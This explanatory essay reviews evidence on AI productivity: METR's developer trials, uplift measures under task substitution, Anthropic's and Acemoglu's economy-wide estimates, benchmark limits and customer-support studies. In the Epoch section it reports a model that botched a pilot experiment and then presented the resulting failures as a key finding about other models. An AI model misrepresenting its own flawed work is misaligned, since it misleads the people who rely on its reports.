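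Unfamiliarity alone may not be enough for AI to speed developers up much, though. Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers learned a new Python library. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, those with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand.

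Another explanation for the slowdown is that the 16 developers were not early adopters and hadn't learned to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The trial contains very little evidence on this. Developers with previous Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that expertise helps. After the paper appeared, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, corrected their reported experience to over 100 hours. With both included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell to about zero.

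### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. METR gave outside experts a detailed description of the trial, and they also predicted a speedup. On average, 34 economists predicted 39% less time and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38% less.

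The developers knew fairly well which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. This error probably helped sustain the slowdown, because using AI was optional even on tasks randomly assigned to allow it. A developer who wanted to work fast and noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

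Some of the developers may have valued things other than speed. One said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial ended, 69% kept using Cursor. People can reasonably prefer a slower method that tires them less, but that doesn't explain why the developers believed it was faster.

In the Upwork experiment, by contrast, freelancers who had used Copilot underestimated the gain, putting it at 35% on average when the measured figure was 55.8%. Peng and colleagues showed the control group a one-minute video of the tool and asked them the same question, and their average guess was also 35%. METR's developers likewise barely changed their estimates after weeks of work. Self-reports of this kind seem to reflect expectations more than experience.

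That is a problem for any survey in which early adopters report their own gains. People can only decide whether to use a tool or join a trial based on the gain they expect, so if their expectations are badly wrong, the keenest users may not be the ones who benefit most.

### METR's late-2025 trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source developers. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks, which were again randomised individually.

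METR estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new recruits' by only 4%, with an interval for the recruits from 15% less time to 9% more. The first trial's estimate of a 19% increase covers 16 people, while the 18% cut covers only the ten who were willing to return, so the change between them is not a reliable measure of half a year's progress in AI. The new recruits' result is a little surprising, since the first trial had suggested that smaller and younger projects would benefit more. However, the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference between them may be chance.

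| Trial | Participants | Tools | Average change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 70 freelancers who finished | Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | In-house features, 2024 | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three firms | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests (users only) | 6% to 46% more |
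| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same 16 | Late-2025 tools | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new recruits | 47 open-source developers | Late-2025 tools | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

METR does not think its own figures are a good measure of AI's effect on these developers, because more and more of the people it approached refused to do half their work without AI. This was common by late 2025. One developer compared programming by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Becker and colleagues had worried that heavy AI users might stay out of the first trial, and one participant told them afterwards that he or she was unlikely to join another because it would mean working without AI.

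Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore underrepresented both the developers who expected most from AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate.

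METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and the lower pay was a secondary reason. Because the pay and the tools changed together, the trial's results can't show how much each contributed. A developer who turns down $50 an hour to work without AI might have accepted $150. METR lists higher pay among its possible remedies, along with shorter trials and a fixed task for everyone.

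Some smaller problems probably push in the same direction. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI were unusually easy, which would make AI look less useful. Other problems could bias the result either way. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while waiting and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, or took on different kinds of work once they had agents.

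### How much the missing work could matter

In arguing that its estimate is too low, METR assumes that the developers and tasks it missed would have shown larger gains. The direct evidence for this is that people expected larger gains, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be far off.

METR's published data allow a partial test. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), compared tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour with all other tasks. The estimated speed-up was 12% on the first group, 5% on the rest and 6% overall. This suggests that developers' expectations partly predicted their gains, which supports METR's reading. The expectations were still far too optimistic if developers thought AI would save an hour on tasks of a few hours. TFD did not calculate confidence intervals,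 so the gap between 12% and 5% could be partly or wholly noise.

Speed-ups varied more between developers than between tasks. The highest estimate for a single developer was 25%. TFD roughly estimates the speed-up for the full sample by assuming that half of the work is missing and that the missing half gains 7 percentage points more, the difference between the two sets of tasks. This adjustment raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 9.5% and the highest developer estimate from 25% to 28.5%. The average of the two results is 19%, which TFD reports as 20% because it uses unrounded figures.

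TFD deliberately uses inputs that favour a large speed-up and says that the method cannot truly correct for selection. Two of those inputs look too generous. The first treats half of all tasks as missing, but the survey found only that 30% to 50% of developers withheld *some* tasks, and METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. The second gives the single best result among 57 developers as much weight as the average of all of them.

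However, the calculation could be too cautious in one respect. It assumes that the missing work resembles the most favourable work in the sample, but AI may have saved more time on the tasks people withheld than on any they submitted. Cutting 20 hours to 2 is a 90% saving. If such work made up a fifth of what developers would otherwise have done, measured in hours without AI, and the rest showed the new recruits' 4% saving, the overall saving would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 90, or about 21%. If AI only halved the time on the missing fifth, the overall saving would be about 13%.

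The same arithmetic limits how large a time saving selection could have hidden. For AI to have halved these developers' total time, more than half of their work would have to be missing from the trial, even if AI saved 90% of the time on all the missing work. At the favourable end of the new recruits' interval, 15% less time, almost half would still have to be missing. A true saving of 15% or 25% in late 2025 therefore fits METR's data well, but a doubling of speed across all the developers' work would require much more selection than METR describes.

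The trial's average result applies to experienced open-source developers who were willing to work without AI half the time for $50 an hour. It is much less informative about developers who have reorganised their whole working day around AI agents.

### If someone repeated the trial elsewhere

Correcting for missing developers leaves a wider question. Had METR run its first trial in different projects, with different tools or a different way of recruiting, the result would have differed by more than chance. A statistician would write the measured effect as

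measured effect = average effect over all such trials + peculiarities of this trial + chance error

The confidence interval covers only the last term, so anyone who applies it elsewhere is treating the middle term as zero.

Measuring how much effects vary between trials takes several trials, so a meta-analytic reanalysis of the early-2025 data borrows typical values from collections of medical and economic studies. This barely changes METR's own estimate but makes the average effect across trials much more uncertain. With variation typical of economics, developers using AI could take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more on average, and the result of a single new trial could fall outside even that range. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions, which is a much weaker claim than "AI made developers 19% slower".

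Most of that wide range comes from variation borrowed from drug trials and economic studies, and very little comes from METR's own data. Drug trials are an odd comparison for coding tools, and the economic collection contains only six sets of studies, so the method may exaggerate the uncertainty.

The three earliest developer trials to measure time disagree by more than medical or economic trials usually do. On the logarithmic scale that the reanalysis uses, their results were −0.82 (Upwork), −0.24 (Google) and +0.17 (METR in early 2025), with a standard deviation of 0.50. The typical variation between trials is 0.22 in the medical collection and 0.31 in the economic one. Some of the spread among the developer trials is due to chance, and three trials are too few for a precise figure. The trials also differ in almost everything that could plausibly matter, including the participants, the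 code, the tools and the year.

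## Which tasks are counted

An average time saving depends on which tasks are measured as well as which people. The 16 developers in METR's first trial chose which bugs and features to work on, and different choices could have changed the result even with the same people and tools. A representative sample of workers would not remove this dependence, because people do different work once they have AI. An accountant who saves an hour on letters may spend it on charts that she never used to make. Researchers can then measure the time saved on the work she did before or on the work she does now, and the measured saving will usually be larger for the work she does now.

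### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Economists use the term "task substitution" for this shift of working time towards tasks that have become quicker to do. In a May 2026 note on the subject, METR distinguishes three measures of uplift.

Uplift on old tasks is measured on the tasks a person would do on a typical day without AI. It is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available, including any they still do without it. Uplift in value is the value of a day's output with AI, after the person has adjusted their tasks, divided by the value of a day's output without AI.

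Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, give definitions that amount to

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

where t₀ and t₁ are the times a task takes before and after AI, x₀ and x₁ are how many of that task the person does, u is the value of everything they produce, and Σ adds up over all tasks.

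METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour, and she finishes four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, her old day's work would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. Without AI, her new day's work would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or +41%.

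METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures always come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer's choices imply that her gain is between 33% and 50%. With AI, she could finish her old work in six hours and use the other two to do more of the same mix, making her output worth 33% more. If she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least that much to her. Without AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new mix in eight hours, but she chose four documents and four pull requests. That old output must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds of her new output, so the new output is worth at most 50% more.

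The same inequalities apply to the cost of living, a result METR credits to a 1924 paper by the economist A. A. Konüs. The time a task takes corresponds to the price of a good, and the working day to a shopper's budget. The Laspeyres index measures inflation using the goods people bought before prices changed, which overstates the rise in living costs because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. The Paasche index uses the goods they bought afterwards and understates the rise. The uplift on old tasks is one divided by the Laspeyres index, and the uplift on new tasks is one divided by the Paasche index.

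The ordering holds if people choose their tasks to get the most value from their time and know how much AI speeds up each one. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. METR adds that people may use AI on a task to learn, and that there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

Accurate beliefs are probably the weakest of these assumptions, since the developers in METR's own study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Suppose the engineer makes the same mistake. AI lengthens each pull request from 1 hour to 1.2, but she believes it helps and switches to two documents and five pull requests a day. The uplift is then −9% on old tasks and −12.5% on new tasks, which reverses their order. By METR's formula, the value of her output falls by 21%, which is below both bounds.

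When people do judge correctly, the three measures diverge more as AI gets faster. In METR's more extreme version of the example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and with it she produces four of each. Her old work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of +67%. Her new work would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of +200%. The value of her output rises from 1.79 to 4, or +124%. She could truthfully say either that AI has tripled her speed on her new work or that it would cut the time her old work takes by 40%.

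### Cadillac tasks

The gap between time saved and value gained is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". The name seems to come from Cunningham's (2026) draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which suggests that AI has had much the same effect as cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while leaving other car prices unchanged. Someone who buys a Cadillac only at the new price has not gained value equal to the old price, because they were never willing to pay it.

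Cunningham also imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A person who never bought gold now spends 1% of their income on it. Valuing that gold at the old price overstates their gain, because they were already managing perfectly well with steel and bronze. At that price, the gold would have cost their entire income, so the machine would appear to have doubled what they can afford.

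In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build apps for himself once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They say it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased, because he had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests the apps were worth little to him compared with the effort of building them without AI.

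This reasoning only sets an upper limit on a task's value. If an app would have taken three months and nobody built it, it was worth less than three months of other work, but it could still have been worth two months. In the example, earlier tools had already reduced the effort needed to build such apps and he still did not build them, so they must have been worth less to him than even the reduced effort.

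### What early adopters report

Early adopters have had the most time to rearrange their work around AI and are probably best at finding tasks that suit it, so the speed-ups they report are likely to be closer to uplift on new tasks than the speed-ups new users report. Cunningham gives his own use of ChatGPT as an example. If he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours, he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He guesses that his real gain is much smaller than a doubling, because AI mostly speeds up things he wouldn't otherwise spend time on.

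Usage logs have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the estimated time for a person's tasks without AI by the estimated time with it. People had already chosen to give these tasks to an agent, so the ratio probably exceeds even the uplift on all their new tasks.

Asking people about value instead of time may not remove the bias. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, but it warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the increase. Someone who has just finished a month's project in an afternoon may find it hard to judge the project's value without thinking of the month it would otherwise have taken.

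Early adopters' figures are an even worse guide to how much AI would help with their colleagues' current work. Suppose the engineer with the fivefold speed-up has a colleague who uses AI equally well but spends seven hours a day on documents and only one on pull requests. AI would cut her present workload from 8 hours to 7.2. Even if she rearranged her work, its value would rise by only 22% if the best use of her time was still to spend an eighth of it on pull requests.

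| Case | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast, half the day | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Pull requests five times as fast, half the day | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| Pull requests five times as fast, an eighth of the day | +11% | +22% | +50% |

An employer who heard that the engineer now works three times as fast might expect the same 200% gain from her colleague, whose immediate gain is 11%. Testing their skill with the tool would not reveal the error, because they are equally skilled.

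Task substitution also makes it harder to compare trials over time. Cunningham notes that developers in METR's first trial mostly weren't using AI when they chose their tasks, whereas developers in later trials would be using it. The first trial was therefore closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. Developers in the second trial chose their work knowing what AI could do, though many withheld tasks from the trial that they didn't want to do by hand. Part of the difference between the two results may therefore come from changes in the tasks rather than in the AI tools.

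### An estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, extrapolates to the whole American economy from tasks that people brought to a chatbot. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI, and how long it had taken the user with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that using AI saved 80% of the time. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the savings by time and wages.

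METR reduces the calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times as fast. The gain in output is then

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.609 ≈ 0.177

which METR gives as roughly 17%. Anthropic's own headline figure is 1.8% a year, which is the same gain spread over the ten years that Tamkin and McCrory assume AI will take to reach every workplace.

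The logarithm involves an assumption about task substitution. If nobody rearranged their work, saving 80% of the time on 11% of it would free 8.8% of working hours, enough for about 10% more output. Using ln 5 assumes that people do more of a task as it gets faster, so that they continue to spend the same share of their time on it. Cunningham gives a more general formula:

new output / old output = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 / (ε − 1))

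Here s is the share of time that the tasks took before AI, β is the speed-up, and ε measures how readily people switch between tasks. With s = 0.11 and β = 5, output rises by 10% if people can't switch at all (ε = 0), by 19% as ε approaches 1, and by 44% if ε is 2. The 19% is the ln 5 case, where the rise in log output is 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177.

The estimated gain also depends on when researchers measure the share. If ε is 2 and the tasks take 11% of people's time *after* they have rearranged their work, the gain is only 10%, because people who switch readily would have spent far less time on those tasks before AI.

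Tamkin and McCrory took their list of tasks from O*NET and had Claude estimate the share of each occupation's working time spent on each one. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, although it might seem to be a lower bound because O*NET describes jobs largely as they were before AI. METR's reason is that the fivefold speed-up comes from particular requests to Claude, while the 11% covers whole groups of tasks. For example, one O*NET entry for secretaries covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude may write a memo from supplied material five times as fast as a person could, but it may not speed up every document in the group as much.

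Substitution within a group of tasks can hide this difference. Suppose a secretary used to spend ten hours a week on sensitive letters that AI can't help with. She now spends nine hours on letters and one hour using Claude to write summaries that would have taken five hours without it. The two tasks together still take ten hours, and her conversations show a fivefold speed-up, but AI has saved her no time on any letter. METR notes that with enough substitution of this kind, even an enormous speed-up on the observed tasks is consistent with almost no gain in value.

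If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a quarter of the old work in each group, the same arithmetic would give 0.0275 × ln 5, or about 4%. Nobody has measured that fraction. According to METR, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues) later calculated bounds for different values of ε, but also assumed that every task within an O*NET group speeds up equally.

Anthropic acknowledges that people probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with most. Its estimate also leaves out the time users spend checking or correcting the work after the conversation ends. Other choices could make the figure too low, since Tamkin and McCrory count tasks missing from their sample as having no gain and assume AI will not improve for ten years. The estimate is a useful calculation of what would follow if every instance of a task were like the ones people now bring to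 Claude, but there is only weak evidence that they are.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Researchers who build benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, also have to choose tasks, and they need ones they can grade quickly and often. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that this favours clean tasks with definite answers. Even on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks that OpenAI built at great expense, models soon matched industry experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its benchmark tasks differ from real ones, which includes automatic scoring and no interaction with other agents.

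Some benchmark designers choose areas where they expect AI to matter most. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that their test leaves out government and real estate for this reason. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but it makes the average score a poor guide to what AI can do in a typical office.

The research group Epoch AI has tried using its own employees' work instead. In November 2026, Hong reported that six models had attempted real Epoch tasks and none had met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark performance, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

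Epoch described its method when it reported an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

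*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to a human employee's work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

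Meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. But the test measures whether AI can replace an employee on a task, not uplift. A flawed draft can still save time if the mistakes are easy to find and fix, and employees can normally give a model more than one attempt.

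The eleven tasks all come from Epoch, a single research organisation, so they are a narrow sample of ordinary work. Epoch has already changed the list. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult, but the scores then understate how much of Epoch's original workload AI can handle.

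## Customer support: from one firm's rollout to the occupation

Epoch's staff had to judge each piece of AI work for themselves. Customer support is easier to measure, because agents do much the same job thousands of times and their employers already record how long each conversation takes and whether it solved the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) use such records to study 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

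The AI tool, which a separate company had built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the tool, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

### How the rollout identifies an effect

Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service. The share of a typical team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, so for some months, some people in an office used the AI while others did the same job without it.

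Managers, not a lottery, decided who went first, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Agents who had the tool resolved 2.5 issues per hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but the agents who got it had already been resolving 2.0 beforehand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compare how each agent's performance changed on getting the tool with how it changed over the same months among agents without it. Their equation amounts to

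issues resolved per hour = agent effect + month effect + tenure effect + β × AI + error

where AI is 1 in months when the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise. The agent effect absorbs lasting differences in ability, the month effect absorbs events such as the tax season, and the tenure effect absorbs the usual improvement with practice. β then measures the effect of AI, provided that agents with the tool would otherwise have improved at the same rate as agents without it.

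The estimated gain is 0.47 issues per hour, or 24%, when controlling only for month and location. It falls to 0.30, or 15%, after adding the agent and tenure effects. Over a third of the apparent gain therefore came from differences in which agents had the tool and how experienced they were.

Managers could still have favoured agents who were about to improve. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person on the agent's team got access, and the estimate rose to 0.55 issues per hour. A randomised pilot at the company with about 50 agents gave similar results to the main analysis, although the control group's data were missing and the researchers had to use all other untreated agents instead. The evidence that the tool helped is strong, but the size of the gain is less certain than a single figure of 15% suggests.

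### Who gained, and what they learned

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before AI was introduced. With AI, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour. The top fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Gains also depended on experience, separately from skill. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New agents who had AI from the start were resolving 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

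The tool probably passed on the best agents' methods. Its makers gave top performers' chats extra weight in training, and once weaker agents had the tool, their messages became more like those of stronger agents. The best agents had little to learn from their own methods and may sometimes have accepted an adequate suggestion when they could have written a better reply.

Occasional software outages gave a rough test of whether agents had learned anything lasting. Agents who had used the tool for three months finished chats faster during an outage than they had before getting it, but agents with only a month of use were not much faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and customers may have had different problems during outages.

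If the learning is real, a trial lasting a few weeks would miss part of the benefit. METR's trials might miss part of it too, because whatever developers learn from AI also speeds up the tasks they do without it.

Managers allocated the training, so the support agents were not self-selected enthusiasts. On average, the agents followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions. Those who followed it least in their first month still gained about 10%, compared with nearly 25% for those who followed it most. Because the 15% average gain includes many reluctant users, it is a better guide to typical workers than a result from volunteers. But it comes from one company that had chosen to buy the tool.

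### What was particular to the site

The most obvious peculiarity is that so many agents were new. Contact centres lose about 60% of their agents each year, according to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. An office with a stable, experienced staff would probably gain less on average, though reweighting the results by experience could partly correct for this difference.

The company also had a large archive of chats, with records of which ones had ended well. A small firm, or one whose products change every few months, would have less data to train a tool on, and the company's tool made no suggestions on topics where it lacked data. Models newer than GPT-3 would depend less on such an archive, so a company installing an assistant today might gain more than this one did.

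The effect was probably larger because the agents worked by text chat. They finished each chat 8.5% faster but handled 15% more chats per hour, because they could also keep more conversations going at once. A telephone agent can talk to only one caller at a time, so the same 8.5% time saving would allow about 9% more calls, and reading suggestions while talking might reduce the saving.

The tool also probably helped more in technical support than it would in a centre that mostly resets passwords, where agents already know the answers. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, and chats about the most common ones, such as payroll and account access, by about 10%.

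The agents had good reason to turn saved time into output. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and the targets included chats per hour and resolution rates. New chats went to whoever was available. By contrast, someone on a fixed salary who finishes a report early may have an easier afternoon without producing more.

### A larger trial at Alibaba

A later experiment shows how much these differences can matter. In *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 support agents an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The agents handled returns, refunds and deliveries on the shopping site Taobao. All had been in the job for less than a year, so the software company's results would suggest a large gain.

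Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Agents identified the customer's issue 8.2% faster and received slightly higher ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

Ni and colleagues measured time per chat instead of issues resolved per hour, but the software company's agents also did better on that measure. They cut their time per chat by 8.5%, nearly eight times as much as Alibaba's agents did. Low use of the suggestions explains only part of the difference. Alibaba's agents used them in about 29% of their chats on an average day, but they would have saved only an estimated 4.2% of their time per chat even if they had used them in every chat.

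The job itself explains more. Alibaba's assistant helped only in the opening stage of a chat, when the agent works out the problem and proposes a solution. Identifying the issue took about 36 seconds of a chat lasting nearly eight minutes, so even doing it instantly would have shortened the chat by only about 8%. Agents then often had to wait for a seller or another system to approve the solution, and the assistant gave them no new authority to settle complaints. Even without the assistant, the control group had a searchable library of standard replies and a chatbot that dealt with some customers before they reached a person.

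| | Software company, 2020–21 | Alibaba, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5,172, with mixed experience | 5,940, all in their first year |
| Typical chat | 40 minutes, technical problems | 8 minutes, returns and refunds |
| Average time per chat | 8.5% less | 1.1% less |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more issues resolved per hour | 5.9% less time per chat, much higher ratings |
| Strongest fifth of agents | No clear change in output, slightly lower quality | No clear change in time, lower ratings |

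The pattern of who gained carried over much better than the size of the gain. At Alibaba, ratings for the weakest fifth of agents rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the strongest fifth fell by nearly 0.3 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. The weakest agents used the assistant most, in 39% of their chats, and the strongest used it least, in 18%. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the routines of good agents, who began to spend longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer. They call this evidence suggestive because they did not randomise how agents switched between chats.

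Ni and colleagues also cite a study of online chats by Zhang and Narayandas, in which AI suggestions led to faster replies and happier customers, again with larger gains for less experienced agents. But weaker performers don't gain most in every kind of work. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises a trial that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. Unlike a support agent, who receives a suggested reply to a particular question, an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

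Employers can also measure gains in sales. Imas reports that customer service chatbots raised an online retailer's sales by 16% in a set of field experiments, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025). Unlike the 15% gain at the software company, this figure measures sales, which could rise without any agent working faster.

### From support agents to the whole economy

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) uses early experiments, including the one on support agents, to estimate what AI will add to the American economy over ten years. The method rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that gives the approximate gain as

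gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu begins with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work, weighted by pay. Only about 23% of that work would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving in labour costs, Acemoglu takes the 14% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave in the first version of their paper and a 40% time saving from an experiment on professional writing by Noy and Zhang. The average of the two is 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%. The result is

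0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it.

Replacing the 14% with Alibaba's 1.1% would lower the result to about 0.5%. Using the 34% gain for novices from the same early version would raise it to about 0.9%. The choice of support centre therefore matters, but the effect stays small either way. Anthropic's calculation from Claude conversations gives about 18% over ten years, because it assumes a much larger time saving on more than twice the share of work.

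A bigger weakness is that the estimate uses two experiments to represent every task AI might affect. Acemoglu thinks this makes even 0.66% too high. The early evidence comes from tasks, such as support chats, that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear record of success. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of a good result. Allowing for smaller savings on these tasks brings the estimate below 0.53%.

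The opposite objection is that the experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and AI can now do many tasks that those models could not. Both the share of tasks AI affects and the saving on each could therefore be larger than Acemoglu assumed.

### Why call centre jobs are a poor test

If AI makes support agents more productive, the effect may show up in the number of jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

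In the Philippines, where most of the software company's agents worked, the industry is still growing. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports industry figures showing that full-time staff rose by 4%, or more than 60,000 people, to 1.68 million. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts employment in the wider outsourcing sector at about 1.9 million in 2025. But growth may be weakening. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that export revenue from services is still rising but employment is growing more slowly.

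Neither trend is good evidence for or against the 15% estimate, because the number of jobs also depends on how much support customers want:

jobs = issues that agents handle / issues each agent handles

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company they studied could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours. But shorter waits and better service might lead more customers to ask for help. A 5.3% fall in jobs would mean that agents were handling about 9% more issues if every agent in the world had become 15% more productive, but 5.3% fewer if productivity had not changed, so employment figures alone can't show whether the amount of work rose or fell. In the Philippines, a 15% productivity gain and 4% more staff would together imply about 20% more work, some of which may have moved there from richer countries. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped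 U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports the related argument that cheaper service increases demand for it.

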